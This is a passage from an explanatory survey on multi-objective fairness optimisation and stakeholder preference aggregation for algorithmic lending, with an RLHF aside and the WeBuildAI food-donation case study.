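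The lender could also reach the middle of the range by mixing Models 1 and 3. For example, it could flip a coin for each applicant and use Model 1 for heads and Model 3 for tails. On average, it would still make 90 loans, with 48 repayers and 5.5 defaulters in group A, and 24 repayers and 12.5 defaulters in group B.

| | Accuracy | DPR | EOD | AOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 82% | 0.67 | 0 | 0.01 |
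| Coin flip, on average | 82% | 0.68 | 0 | 0.02 |

The lottery's EOD is zero because Model 1 favours creditworthy people in group A by as much as Model 3 favours those in group B. The lottery matches Model 2 on accuracy and EOD and is slightly better on DPR, so Model 2 would no longer be Pareto-optimal if the lender considered only these three measures.

These are averages over many coin flips. In a single batch of 200 applicants, chance alone would typically leave an EOD of about 0.04. The lender has to flip separately for each applicant. If it flipped once and used the selected model for everyone, the EOD would be 0.20 whichever way the coin landed.

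Stakeholders may still reject a lottery. The two models disagree on at least 34 of the 200 applicants, so a coin flip would decide whether those people got a loan. US law entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal, and a coin flip is not a fact about the applicant. People could also reapply until they were approved, unless the lender stored each person's result. Wei and Niethammer note that a completely random classifier is perfectly fair by almost every measure, but that people would be reluctant to accept its low accuracy and arbitrariness. Of these two objections, only arbitrariness applies to the lender's lottery, which is as accurate as Model 2.

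One argument for the lottery is that two identical applicants would have the same chance, which is all that Dwork and colleagues' version of individual fairness requires. San Francisco also used a lottery to assign school places, but only among children with equal priority, whereas a loan applicant who loses the lottery may be more creditworthy than one who wins. Some fairness algorithms, including Jung and colleagues' algorithm and the widely used exponentiated gradient method, produce lotteries by default, so a developer could deploy a lottery without asking stakeholders whether they accept it.

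### Searching without weights

Multiple-gradient descent finds Pareto-optimal models without asking anyone for weights. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a loss fastest, so ordinary training steps the opposite way. With several losses, there are several gradients, g₁ to gₖ. At each step, the method finds the weights α₁ to αₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, that make the combined arrow

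d = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + αₖgₖ

as short as possible. It then steps in the direction −d. If the step is small enough, every loss falls.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients of its error and unfairness are (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1). The shortest weighted average of these gradients uses weights of 0.54 and 0.46, which gives d = (0.31, 0.46). A small step against d lowers error and unfairness by about 0.31 each per unit of step size. Weights of 0.9 on error and 0.1 on unfairness would give d = (0.85, 0.10), and a small step against it would lower error by 0.85 per unit but raise unfairness by 0.325.

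The process stops when d reaches zero, because no small step can then improve every objective at once. Where it stops depends on where it started, so developers run it from many random starting points and discard any model if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The method works for neural networks and other models trained with gradients.

Evolutionary search needs no gradients, so it works with any kind of model and can use the real DPR, which jumps each time an applicant crosses the cut-off. NSGA-II, a popular algorithm of this kind, starts with a set of random settings, such as the depth of the decision trees. It trains a model with each and sorts the models into ranks. The first rank contains the models that no other model beats, the second contains those that only first-rank models beat, and so on. The algorithm keeps the best-ranked models, favouring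 those with few close neighbours to keep the set spread out, and creates new settings by combining and randomly changing the old ones. Its successor, NSGA-III, keeps models near evenly spaced directions instead, which works better with more than two or three objectives.

Evolutionary methods require a full training run for every candidate model. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that these methods scale poorly to large neural networks, and gives this as the reason weighted sums dominate fairness work in deep learning. A lender with a few thousand customer records and a model that trains in seconds doesn't have this problem.

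| Method | What people have to supply | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Exchange rates between measures | Expensive models; people who trade at constant rates |
| Limits | A limit on every measure but one | Legal duties and other fixed demands |
| Chebyshev | How serious a shortfall on each measure is | People who want to avoid a very bad result on any measure |
| Multiple-gradient descent | Nothing until the search is over | Models that learn by gradients |
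| Evolutionary or hyperparameter search | Nothing until the search is over | Models of any kind that are cheap to train |

### Weights before or after the search

A lender can ask people for their priorities first and train one model to match, or it can search for many Pareto-optimal models first and let people choose among them. Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, argues that searches reliably find Pareto-optimal models whether or not priorities guide them. If so, the choice between the two approaches depends on values other than Pareto optimality.

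Champion's main evidence is an experiment by Suyun Liu and Luis Nunes Vicente on predicting people's incomes. They compared a multiple-gradient method with one that repeatedly changed a limit on unfairness. The multiple-gradient method did better on parts of the front when fairness concerned gender, and the limit method did better on parts of it when fairness concerned race. Across 40 datasets, the results were close. But these problems were all convex, meaning their losses have no misleading local low points. On non-convex problems, Liu and Vicente couldn't get good enough fronts from the limit method to make the comparison. Champion mentions this only in a footnote and calls for wider analysis. This is a substantial exception because training a neural network is a non-convex problem.

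The two approaches differ more clearly in the computation they need and the control they offer. If the lender wants one model and trusts its weights, a single steered search takes the least computation. To map the whole front with steered searches, it has to run many of them with different weights, and evenly spaced weights tend to produce models that cluster in some parts of the front and leave gaps in others. According to Champion, unsteered searches cover the front more evenly, so they offer finer control even to someone who knew their priorities from the start. They can also update the front as new data arrive without starting again.

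Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) write in *Towards Fairness-Aware Multi-Objective Optimization* that choosing a model afterwards becomes harder as the number of measures grows. If ten models are enough to cover the Pareto front for two measures, covering it equally densely takes about 100 models for three measures and 10,000 for five. Yu and colleagues also describe an interactive approach, in which people adjust their priorities as they see results, but warn that this can be arduous. Stating priorities in advance is also difficult, because people must know enough about the problem to express them accurately.

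Sometimes people don't need to trade one objective for another. Chowdhry, Aishwaryaprajna and colleagues, in *Discovering Trade-offs in Fairness and Accuracy*, trained models on German credit data for accuracy and six measures of fairness between men and women. In some cases they got a range of models with different compromises, and in others a model that was both accurate and fair. A lender that asked people to weight the objectives before training any models might make them consider a trade-off that the data don't require. The dataset contains only 1,000 applicants, though, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

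*A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework* (Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) presents ManyFairHPO, which uses NSGA-III to search model settings for the best combinations of predictive performance and four fairness measures. Three of these compare groups and correspond to demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. The fourth assesses whether individuals with the same recorded outcome get the same prediction. People assign weights only after they have seen how the measures conflict.

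The researchers ran it ten times on each of five datasets with each of three types of model. To test whether searching for all the measures at once gives worse results, they compared it with separate searches that each covered performance and one fairness measure. They scored each front by its hypervolume, which is the volume of possible results that the front's models beat. The hypervolumes from the two kinds of search had a correlation of 0.991. This shows that the joint search did well where the separate searches did well, but not that it did equally well, because a search that always reached 90% of the separate result would have a correlation of 1. Each run tried only 1,000 settings. Even if all of them were Pareto-optimal, they would cover a five-measure front as thinly as six models cover a two-measure front.

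ManyFairHPO beat the exponentiated gradient method in most runs in nine of 12 settings for demographic parity, and in about two thirds of the settings for equalised odds. The comparison somewhat favours ManyFairHPO, because any model on its Pareto front could be chosen, while the other method started from the most accurate configuration. Still, the result suggests that a lender should try adjusting ordinary hyperparameters before buying specialised fairness software.

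A case study on law-school admissions illustrates why people might want to see the front before settling on weights. Robertson and colleagues invented a plausible story about a university and its diversity committee, including the decisions they make. The two parties first agree on weights of 0.5 for performance and 0.5 for demographic parity. The search then reveals a conflict between parity and individual fairness. A model that favours group parity accepts 13% of Black applicants, while one that favours individual fairness accepts 8%. The first model reduces the gap in acceptance rates from 23 percentage points to 18 but admits more students who, based on the data, seem likely to struggle. Both parties worry that poor results could reinforce prejudice, so they change the weights to 0.5 for performance, 0.2 for parity and 0.3 for individual fairness.

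ManyFairHPO also has the weakness of weighted sums at its last step. It searches the front, including the dents, but then picks the model with the best weighted sum of the measures. If it found the lender's three models and people cared only about accuracy and DPR, no weights would lead it to pick Model 2. Robertson and colleagues say they use the sum for simplicity and that other formulas are possible. A lender should use another formula, or show people the models and let them choose.

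For a small credit model, it seems better to search for candidate models before applying the survey's weights. The lender can then update the weights if people revise their answers, without retraining. But a developer who has already seen the list of candidates can pick weights to justify a favourite. Fixing the aggregation rule and the scale before the search removes most of that freedom.

### Eight fairness ratios with assumed stakeholders

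Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, put stakeholders' weights directly into training. They define eight fairness measures, all of them ratios of the model's average prediction for a disadvantaged group to its average prediction for an advantaged one. Three yes-or-no choices produce the eight:

- A measure compares either whole groups or matched pairs of individuals, one from each group.
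- It either accepts differences in merit between groups as legitimate or treats them as a result of systemic disadvantage. In the first case, it compares only people with a similar "fair-risk score", which a simple model predicts from one supposedly fair attribute, such as credit history.
- It covers either everyone or only people with a positive recorded outcome, as equal opportunity does.

Rahman and colleagues call the measures that don't allow for differences in merit "intersectional". The word normally refers to combinations of characteristics, such as being both Black and female, but each dataset in these experiments has one protected attribute with two groups.

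Training minimises

L − λR, where R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w₈R₈.

L is the average prediction loss, the w terms are the stakeholders' weights, and λ sets the overall importance of fairness. The researchers trained a small neural network this way on four datasets, covering income, reoffending (COMPAS), medical visits and German credit. As λ rose, fairness generally improved and accuracy fell. Results were most erratic on the German dataset, which has 1,000 records.

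For COMPAS, Rahman and colleagues gave each stakeholder one measure. Public-safety advocates got the measure that compares matched individuals who did reoffend, and civil-rights organisations got the one that compares average predictions for whole groups. No advocates or organisations took part. Rahman and colleagues inferred these priorities from the literature and describe them as hypothetical. The experiment therefore tests what happens once weights have been chosen, and offers no evidence about what these stakeholders want.

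| Weights (public safety / civil rights) | Public-safety measure | Civil-rights measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.70 to 0.73 | 0.55 to 0.64 | 96.64% |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 92.62% |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 95.66% |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 96.31% |
| Best for public safety alone | 0.83 | not given | 94.25% |
| Best for civil rights alone | not given | 0.95 | 96.1% |

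The first row gives ranges because the paper reports the starting values only as a range across measures of the same type. With equal weights, the civil-rights organisations get close to their best possible result. The public-safety advocates get 0.70, the bottom of the starting range, so the compromise doesn't improve their result and may make it slightly worse. With a weight of 0.1, they fall below the whole range and are worse off than if nobody had tried to make the model fairer. Rahman and colleagues present these settings as possible compromises but don't compare them with the starting point.

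Equal weights don't produce equal gains because a weighted sum favours whichever measure is easier to raise. Here the civil-rights measure could rise by more than 0.3, but the public-safety measure by only 0.10 to 0.13. Chebyshev scalarisation, applied to each side's possible gain, would instead minimise the larger of the two sides' shortfalls. Of the three compromises, the 0.9/0.1 setting does best on this test by far. It leaves the public-safety advocates about 60% short of their largest possible gain and the civil-rights organisations 17% short, measured from the middle of the starting ranges. It also lowers accuracy by four points.

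The compromise worked better on the medical data. With equal weights, the healthcare providers' measure rose from a starting range of 0.55–0.71 to 0.81, and the public-health officials' measure rose from 0.50–0.56 to 0.93. Accuracy fell by only about 1.5 points.

The 96.64% accuracy on COMPAS is suspicious. Models that use these records to predict reoffending within two years are usually right about two thirds of the time. ManyFairHPO's random forests reached an F1 score, which combines precision and the true-positive rate, of roughly 0.70 to 0.73 on the same data. At the dataset's reoffending rates, that accuracy would mean an F1 score of at least 0.95.

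A likely explanation is label leakage, which happens when a model's inputs contain the answer. ProPublica's file has a column that records whether each defendant reoffended at any time during the follow-up period, and it agrees with the two-year label for about 97% of defendants. A model that had this column could reach 96.64% accuracy by copying it. Rahman and colleagues don't list the network's inputs, so this remains a guess. If it is right, we can learn little about real risk scores from the COMPAS results. Error-based measures conflict least when a model is nearly perfect, so the true compromise could be harder than it appears in the table.

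The formula L − λR also rewards raising the ratio R above 1. If the average prediction is 0.50 for the advantaged group and 0.60 for the disadvantaged one, R is 1.2, which lowers L − λR more than parity would. The ratios in the case studies all stayed below 1, but a larger λ or groups that start closer together could push R above 1. Replacing R with the smaller of R and 1/R would fix this.

Averaging ratios over matched pairs can also hide unfairness to individuals. If one pair has a ratio of 0.5 and another has 1.5, the average is a perfect 1, although the model treats the members of each pair unequally. Average predictions can also be similar when decisions are not. Suppose half of group A have a predicted probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, while everyone in group B has 0.49. The ratio of the averages is 0.98, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the lender accepts half of group A and nobody in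 group B. A lender that uses this method should check the DPR of its actual decisions.

### A compromise on each application

The methods so far look for one compromise that covers the whole model. Vineis and colleagues look for a compromise on each application instead. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) gives the formulas. For stakeholder i, action a and an applicant with record x, the expected reward (the stakeholder's predicted satisfaction) is

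E[qᵢ(a | x)] = Σ P(o | x, a) × qᵢ(x, a, o),

summed over the possible outcomes o. One model predicts the outcome, and another predicts the reward qᵢ, a score from 0 to 1. If an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying in full, a 25% chance of repaying in part and a 25% chance of repaying nothing, and the bank scores these at 0.6, 0.2 and 0, its expected reward from granting the loan is 0.35.

A compromise function then chooses the action. Suppose the expected rewards for this applicant are as follows.

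| | Bank | Applicant | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant the loan | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Grant a smaller loan | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Refuse | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Maximin picks the smaller loan, whose lowest reward is 0.50. The Nash product picks the full loan, by 0.20 to 0.18. Compromise programming, which minimises the straight-line distance to everybody's favourite result, also picks the full loan. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from bargaining theory, maximises the smallest share any party gets of its possible gain, which is the difference between what it would receive without an agreement and the best it could hope for. If everyone would get 0 without an agreement, this solution picks the smaller loan. It is Chebyshev scalarisation with people in place of measures, since maximising the smallest share of a possible gain is the same as minimising the largest shortfall.

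The framework tries all of these functions on past data, scores the results on measures such as accuracy, demographic parity and profit, and selects the function with the best weighted sum. The user sets the weights, and so largely decides which kind of compromise the stakeholders get. Each measure is rescaled between the worst and best results among the functions tried. Adding a poor function can therefore change which one the framework selects, just as adding an irrelevant fourth model changed the lender's vote.

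Vineis and colleagues tested the framework on two cases. The first used data from the lender Lending Club, with the three actions above and a bank, an applicant and a regulator as stakeholders. The second used data on home visits to infants, where the decision was whether to provide the visits and the stakeholders were a healthcare provider, a policymaker and a parent. In the lending case, strategies that relied only on predicted outcomes tended to be more accurate, while the compromise functions did better on demographic parity and made more varied decisions. More training data and a stronger prediction model raised accuracy and profit but did little to change how the compromise functions compared with the other strategies.

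The researchers generated the rewards by writing simple rules for what each kind of stakeholder would want and adding random noise. They gave the regulator a preference for lending to vulnerable applicants, so taking the regulator into account predictably produced fairer lending. When they made the bank and the applicant more self-interested, performance and fairness conflicted more. The results therefore depend on the rewards, which real stakeholders have not yet supplied. The framework also assumes that stakeholders report their preferences honestly, and Vineis and colleagues leave strategic answers to future work.

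A US lender would also face a legal problem, because the lending case includes demographic data among the applicant's details, and weighing a regulator's concern for a particular group might require using the applicant's membership of that group. Compromises on single applications also can't guarantee a result for a whole group, because the DPR depends on all the decisions together.

### The same structure in language models

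Developers of language models face a similar choice when they train on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that a single reward model can't represent groups with different preferences, and shows that training can follow the majority and ignore the minority.

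Suppose 80% of people prefer short answers and 20% prefer long ones. Under the discrete choice model, the single reward that best fits their choices is higher for short answers by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. A language model that maximises this reward always gives short answers, so the 20% who prefer long answers never get them. The alternative is to learn a separate reward for each group and train the language model to maximise the lowest expected reward among the groups, which is maximin again.

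This alternative can reward people for lying about their preferences, as Kleine Buening and colleagues proved. It also needs a common reward scale across groups, which comparisons between answers don't provide. Adding 5 to every reward in one group leaves that group's predicted choices unchanged, but it can change which group counts as the worst off. A developer who trains for the worst-off group therefore has to choose a zero point for each group, and that choice can determine whose preferences the model serves.

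## Testing whether the result is an improvement

The lender now has a model that stakeholders' answers helped to train or select. Before testing whether asking stakeholders helped, the lender has to decide what counts as success, because people can mean four different things when they say such a method "works".

### Four meanings of "it works"

| Meaning | How to check it | When it is the right test |
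|---|---|---|
| Better fairness scores | Calculate the DPR, EOD or another measure on new applicants | A regulator wants a particular gap to shrink |
| A match with the answers | See whether the model does well by the weights or marks that people gave | Developers want to know whether their software follows the participants' wishes |
| Outside approval | Ask people who took no part to compare the new model with the old one | The lender wants to claim public support |
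| Better results in use | Compare what happens to applicants and to the lender | The lender is deciding whether to keep the model |

A method can match stakeholders' answers perfectly and still do worse on fairness measures. Suppose the lender currently uses Model 2 and holds the vote described earlier, in which 65% of people care mainly about accuracy. Averaging everyone's rescaled scores selects Model 1, which matches their answers better, raising the average score from 0.58 to 0.62. But the DPR falls from 0.67 to 0.45, and the EOD widens from 0 to 0.20. The software has worked as intended, but the lender has become less fair to group B because its stakeholders preferred accuracy.

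Real feedback can also improve fairness by one measure while worsening it by another. In Taka and colleagues' second loan study, the personal models trained on "unfair" marks had a DPR for age about 7% worse than the original model's, but their score for counterfactual fairness by age improved by about 2%. Counterfactual fairness is closer to the view of fairness that participants chose most often beforehand.

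A lender can improve its DPR without a survey, so only the other three meanings of "improvement" could justify the expense of asking people.

Good fairness scores don't guarantee approval either. *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025) describes an experiment in which people worked on a cookie-making task with one of two algorithms. A simulation had predicted a fairness score of 7 out of 7 for the algorithm designed to be fair, but the people who used it rated its overall fairness at 3.33, only slightly above the 2.67 for the algorithm designed for efficiency. Their teams also completed fewer cookies (19 against 25). The sample was too small for statistical tests, but the gap of almost four points between the predicted and actual ratings is large enough to take seriously.

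Results from deployment are the most convincing evidence but the hardest to get. The lender sees whether accepted applicants repay, but not whether refused applicants would have, so it can't calculate true-positive rates from live data. It could approve a small random share of the applicants just below the cut-off and see who repays, but that would cost money and take the full term of the loans.

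### Holding back people and answers

The lender should set aside some of its evidence for testing. Suppose it recruits 400 people, uses the answers of 200 to build the model and keeps the other 200 to judge the result. Each person in the first group compares 25 pairs of models. The lender estimates weights from 20 of those answers and checks how well the weights predict the other five.

The prediction rate needs a floor and a ceiling for comparison. The floor is how well everyone's average weights predict each person's answers, because individual weights that do no better don't improve prediction. Asking some questions twice gives the ceiling. If people repeat their answer 82% of the time, they give their usual answer about 90% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), so no set of weights can be expected to predict more than 90% of answers.

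The 200 judges then compare the new model with the old one. They should see the consequences in plain numbers. For example, they could be told that Model 1 rejects six of the 60 creditworthy applicants in group A and nine of the 30 in group B, while Model 2 rejects 12 in group A and six in group B. They shouldn't know which model is new or that the public helped to build it, because either fact alone could lead them to favor it. If 60% of all applicants would prefer the new model, a group of 200 judges has about an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant majority for it.

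### What to compare the model with

Most studies compare the new model only with the original. This comparison is necessary, but adding three controls makes it possible to separate the effect of people's preferences from the effect of changing the model at all.

One useful comparison is with a standard mitigation method set to the same accuracy. If the accuracies differ, the comparison may only show that one method gave up more correct decisions than the other. For example, if the survey leads the lender to Model 2, a lottery between Models 1 and 3 has the same accuracy and EOD and a slightly better DPR, without needing a survey. The survey's contribution would then be the choice of 82% accuracy over 85% or 79%, so the lender has to defend that choice.

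The most important control missing from loan-feedback studies is random feedback. The lender can move each person's "unfair" marks to randomly chosen applications and retrain the model. It should move marks only between applications with the same decision, because otherwise the shuffle could change the overall acceptance rate, which affects the fairness measures by itself. After 99 shuffles, the lender can rank the model trained on the real feedback against the 99 others. If it made no difference which applications people marked, that model would have a one in 20 chance of ranking among the best five.

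The last control is a set of weights chosen by specialists before they see any results. If the judges like the specialists' model as much as the stakeholders', the survey didn't improve the choice. The survey might still have been worth running, because people may accept a decision more readily when they had a say in it, but that needs separate evidence.

### Would another panel choose the same model?

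The lender could have recruited a different panel, and resampling estimates how much the result depends on who was recruited. The lender picks people at random from its own panel, returning each to the pool before the next pick, until it has a new panel of the same size. Some people appear more than once and others not at all. The lender then reruns the whole process with the new panel and records which model wins. It repeats all of these steps about a thousand times, drawing a new panel each time.

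A panel of 20 with the same proportions as in the earlier vote would have 13 people in the accuracy group, four in the parity group and three in the opportunity group. The table shows three possible draws.

| Panel | Accuracy group | Parity group | Opportunity group | Model 1's average | Model 2's average | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 | 4 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.58 | Model 1 |
| Draw 1 | 14 | 4 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.57 | Model 1 |
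| Draw 2 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.60 | Model 2 |
| Draw 3 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.56 | Model 1 |

Over many draws, Model 1 wins about 67% of the time and Model 2 about 33%, so a lender with this panel can't say much about which model its stakeholders prefer. With 837 people in the same proportions, Model 1 would win about 99% of draws.

Resampling does not correct two larger sources of error. If refused applicants never joined the panel, they won't appear in any draw. The 99% figure also holds only under one way of scaling the measures. Without the rescaling, Model 2 came first in the same vote, and a bigger panel would make the lender more certain of that opposite result. The lender should therefore repeat the resampling under each reasonable scale and report all the results.

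The test cases are also a sample. Taka and colleagues' second study used 1,000 test cases, so the pooled model's 0.7-point fall in accuracy means seven fewer correct decisions.

### Who ends up worse off

Averages can improve while some people are worse off, so the lender should report results for each group before and after the change. Moving from Model 1 to Model 2, for instance, lowers creditworthy applicants' chance of a loan by ten percentage points in group A and raises it by ten in group B.

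Even these figures can understate how many people lose loans. Six fewer repayers in group A get loans, which could mean that six lost a loan, or that ten lost one and four others gained one. The lender has both models' decisions on every test applicant, so it can count the losses and gains separately.

People can also lose if the model moves away from what they wanted. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) calculates how well the model serves each person. For every decision between two options, it subtracts 50% from the model's chance of choosing one option and multiplies the result by how strongly the person prefers that option. It then averages these products across decisions. Suppose someone prefers the first option by 2 points in one decision, where the model chooses it 30% of the time, and by 1 point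 in another, where the model chooses it 90% of the time. The products are −0.4 and +0.4, which average zero, so the model serves this person no better than a coin toss.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the calculation to 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models. They tried three ways of combining preferences: maximising total satisfaction, ordinary RLHF, and following one randomly chosen person on each question. Under all three, some people did worse than they would have with coin tosses. Setting a minimum for everyone removed the harm but lowered average satisfaction, and most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people.

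A coin toss is a low standard for a lender that already has a working model. With the same mathematics, the lender can set each person's minimum at their satisfaction with the current model. At least one solution always exists, because the current model meets every minimum. But requiring that nobody become less satisfied would often block any change. For example, if the lender uses Model 1, the accuracy group's favourite, every alternative makes that group less satisfied. Publishing the losses and explaining why they are acceptable is more useful than rejecting every model that causes one.

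### WeBuildAI and the food donations

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) is the fullest early case, covering the process from the first questions to an evaluation. It describes a year of work with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers with surplus food call the organisation. A dispatcher picks a recipient, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day, each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place and often chose whichever recipient was convenient. As a result, 20% of the recipients received 70% of the donations.

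The organisation wanted software to reduce the workload and spread the food more fairly, but its staff weren't sure how to balance fairness against driving time. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers' time but can leave out poorer neighbourhoods.

The researchers recruited three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors, for a total of 23 participants, with one couple counted as a single participant. All but one person were White. The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients rarely know how the food reached them and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, so employees of the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf.

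Each participant built a model of their own priorities, using factors such as travel time, the recipient's size, local poverty and income, and the time since the last donation. They first saw 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients and chose one from each pair. The researchers estimated weights from these choices with a close relative of the discrete choice model that has normally distributed noise. Participants could then write their own scoring rule, giving points for each factor. Thirteen of them later answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update the learned model.

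Fifteen participants compared their learned model with their own written rule without knowing which was which. Ten preferred the learned model and five preferred the rule. The researchers had also asked for choices on 50 new pairs, which they held back for testing. Most studies lack such data. Among the 14 people with complete results, the learned models predicted 83% of choices on average and the written rules 78%. For one participant, the learned model was right only 56% of the time and the written rule 80%, so offering both was sensible. The researchers didn't report how well a single average model would have predicted everyone's choices, so it is hard to tell how much of the 83% comes from fitting a separate model to each person.

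The two methods sometimes produced different priorities for the same person. One staff member's written rule favoured poor neighbourhoods, but her comparisons gave more weight to travel time because comparing pairs reminded her of daily operations. She chose the model learned from her comparisons because she found it more practical. A lender could likewise get different weights from the same people just by changing the format of its questions.

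### The vote on each donation

When a donation arrives, each of the 23 models ranks every eligible recipient, and the software combines the rankings with a Borda count. Nearly all the participants thought that influence should depend on people's roles, so the researchers set each group's share of the votes by averaging the participants' suggestions. Staff got 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.

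Because there are only three staff members, each has about as many votes as five people from recipient organisations or eight donors. Suppose staff and donors rank three recipients in the order 1-2-3, and everyone else ranks them 3-2-1. The first recipient gets 57 × 2 = 114 points, the second 100 and the third 86, so the final ranking matches that of staff and donors. With one vote per participant, they would have only nine of the 23 votes. Participants had good reasons to trust the staff, who know the whole operation, but the result is closer to an advisory vote on the staff's priorities than to an election.

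Dispatchers see the 12 highest-ranked recipients, with each one's score and its average rank among each stakeholder group, and make the final choice.

### The comparison with past allocations

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations that 412 Food Rescue had handled between March and August 2018, with 380 eligible recipients.

| | Dispatchers | Stakeholders' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
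| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the least-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 is perfectly even, 100 is all to one recipient) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

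The algorithm spread the food more evenly than the dispatchers had, sent more of it to poorer areas and shortened the typical drive. The researchers also included a random control, which is rare in this field. Choosing an eligible recipient at random spread the food more evenly still, with a Gini index of 32 compared with the algorithm's 42, so the algorithm's evenness is no evidence that the stakeholders' views helped. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, because random choice would follow the mix of recipients on the list, as the dispatchers' choices roughly did.

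The evaluation did not compare the algorithm with a formula written by a specialist. A rule such as "choose the closest recipient that has waited at least four weeks" might have done as well, without a year of interviews. The simulation also excluded recipients that were closed or didn't take that type of food, but it did not account for unanswered phones and full refrigerators, which a real dispatcher has to deal with too. Some of the food that the algorithm assigned in the simulation might have found no recipient in practice.

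The stakeholders may also have been unusually easy to combine. Wojtowicz and colleagues reanalysed the choices and found that participants differed mostly in how strongly they felt and much less in what they wanted. Letting one randomly chosen participant make each decision would have lost only a limited part of the highest possible total satisfaction. We can therefore learn little from WeBuildAI about what happens when groups want opposite things, as the lender's groups do, and Lee and colleagues leave polarised opinions to later work.

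### How participants reacted

All the participants said that including several groups made the algorithm and the organisation seem fairer and more trustworthy. Eight came to view 412 Food Rescue more favourably, some because they had found the decisions hard to make themselves. Almost everyone was glad that a human dispatcher still made the final decision.

One volunteer reacted differently when she saw that the staff's models gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, the factors that mattered most to her. She still thought the algorithm was fair because many people had built it, but she trusted the organisation less. Showing people each other's priorities can reveal a real conflict, so a lender that publishes its loan officers' weights should expect some applicants to dislike them.

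The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but learned that some gave the recipients' needs just as much weight. One staff member suggested that the organisation had been hearing mainly from the volunteers who complained.

These interviews are good evidence about taking part, but they don't test whether people who weren't involved would approve, because the participants had volunteered, spent hours with the researchers and were judging something they had helped to make.

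### What became of the algorithm

By 2019 the researchers had built the interface into 412 Food Rescue's software and planned to deploy it next. No field results for the voting version seem to have followed. *Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026), a lecture by one of the researchers, still presents the results on historical data.

A simpler tool is in use on Food Rescue Hero, the platform that 412 Food Rescue and many similar organisations work with. Food Rescue Hero says it first interviewed its partner organisations and built a searchable map of recipients. It then added a feature called Suggested Nonprofits. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, the feature grew out of research with WeBuildAI lead author Min Kyung Lee and a colleague. It removes recipients that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest, moving up those that are nearby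 or haven't had a donation for a while. The description doesn't mention personal models or a vote.

The tool also leaves out local need for now, because figures on food insecurity don't cover all the areas where the partners work. In 2019, the staff's models favoured distance and time since the last donation, while the other groups spread their weight more evenly. The gap in the data is a reasonable explanation for leaving out need, but the resulting tool is still closer to the staff's priorities than to the combined vote.

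The only figure on results comes from *People over algorithms*, where Ridge, Food Rescue Hero's director of partner success, reports that recipients in the lowest quarter by number of donations have doubled their count since the feature launched. This is encouraging, but there was no control group, and chance alone could produce a rise that large. If every recipient has the same prospects and gets four donations per period on average, the unluckiest quarter in any one period will average about 1.6. In the next period, those same recipients will average four, two and a half times as many, without any new tool. The true effect could still be large, but measuring it requires a comparison with similar organisations that don't yet have the feature.

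### Work from 2025 and 2026

Field tests of this kind are feasible. 412 Food Rescue has hosted a randomised controlled trial of software that notifies volunteers about pick-ups, and *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* covers a system that researchers optimised using data. Stanford University's *Researchers tap data science to aid volunteering nonprofits* (2026) describes a redesign of the matching systems at Feeding America and VolunteerMatch to balance efficiency and equity. Feeding America's new system sent more donations to smaller food banks and reduced waste. Researchers designed the algorithms in these projects, and there is no sign that they put the balance to a vote. These projects show that an organisation can improve fairness in deployment without crowdsourcing, so a crowdsourced method should have to outperform such a design.

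The groups behind much of the loan research have mostly moved towards better ways of asking people about fairness. *I think this is fair* calls for tools that turn people's own definitions of fairness into computable measures, which are needed before anyone can test whether a model meets those definitions. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) also concerns the assessment stage. Yokota and Nakao, at Fujitsu, write that existing frameworks lack empirical evaluations of how interactive feedback translates into real-world outcomes. The future work they list includes measuring how a model's performance changes for each stakeholder group.

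*Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) describes workshops that asked stakeholders to define success in advance. The workshops were held at Kiva, a non-profit through which individuals fund small loans, and used hypothetical cases about search results and personalised emails. Participants discussed which figures would indicate the highest level of fairness to borrowers or lenders, a middling level and a failure. A lending institution could do this before training a model, so that nobody can pick a flattering measure afterwards.

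### The evidence side by side

| Study | Whose preferences | Model or decisions | Compared with | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
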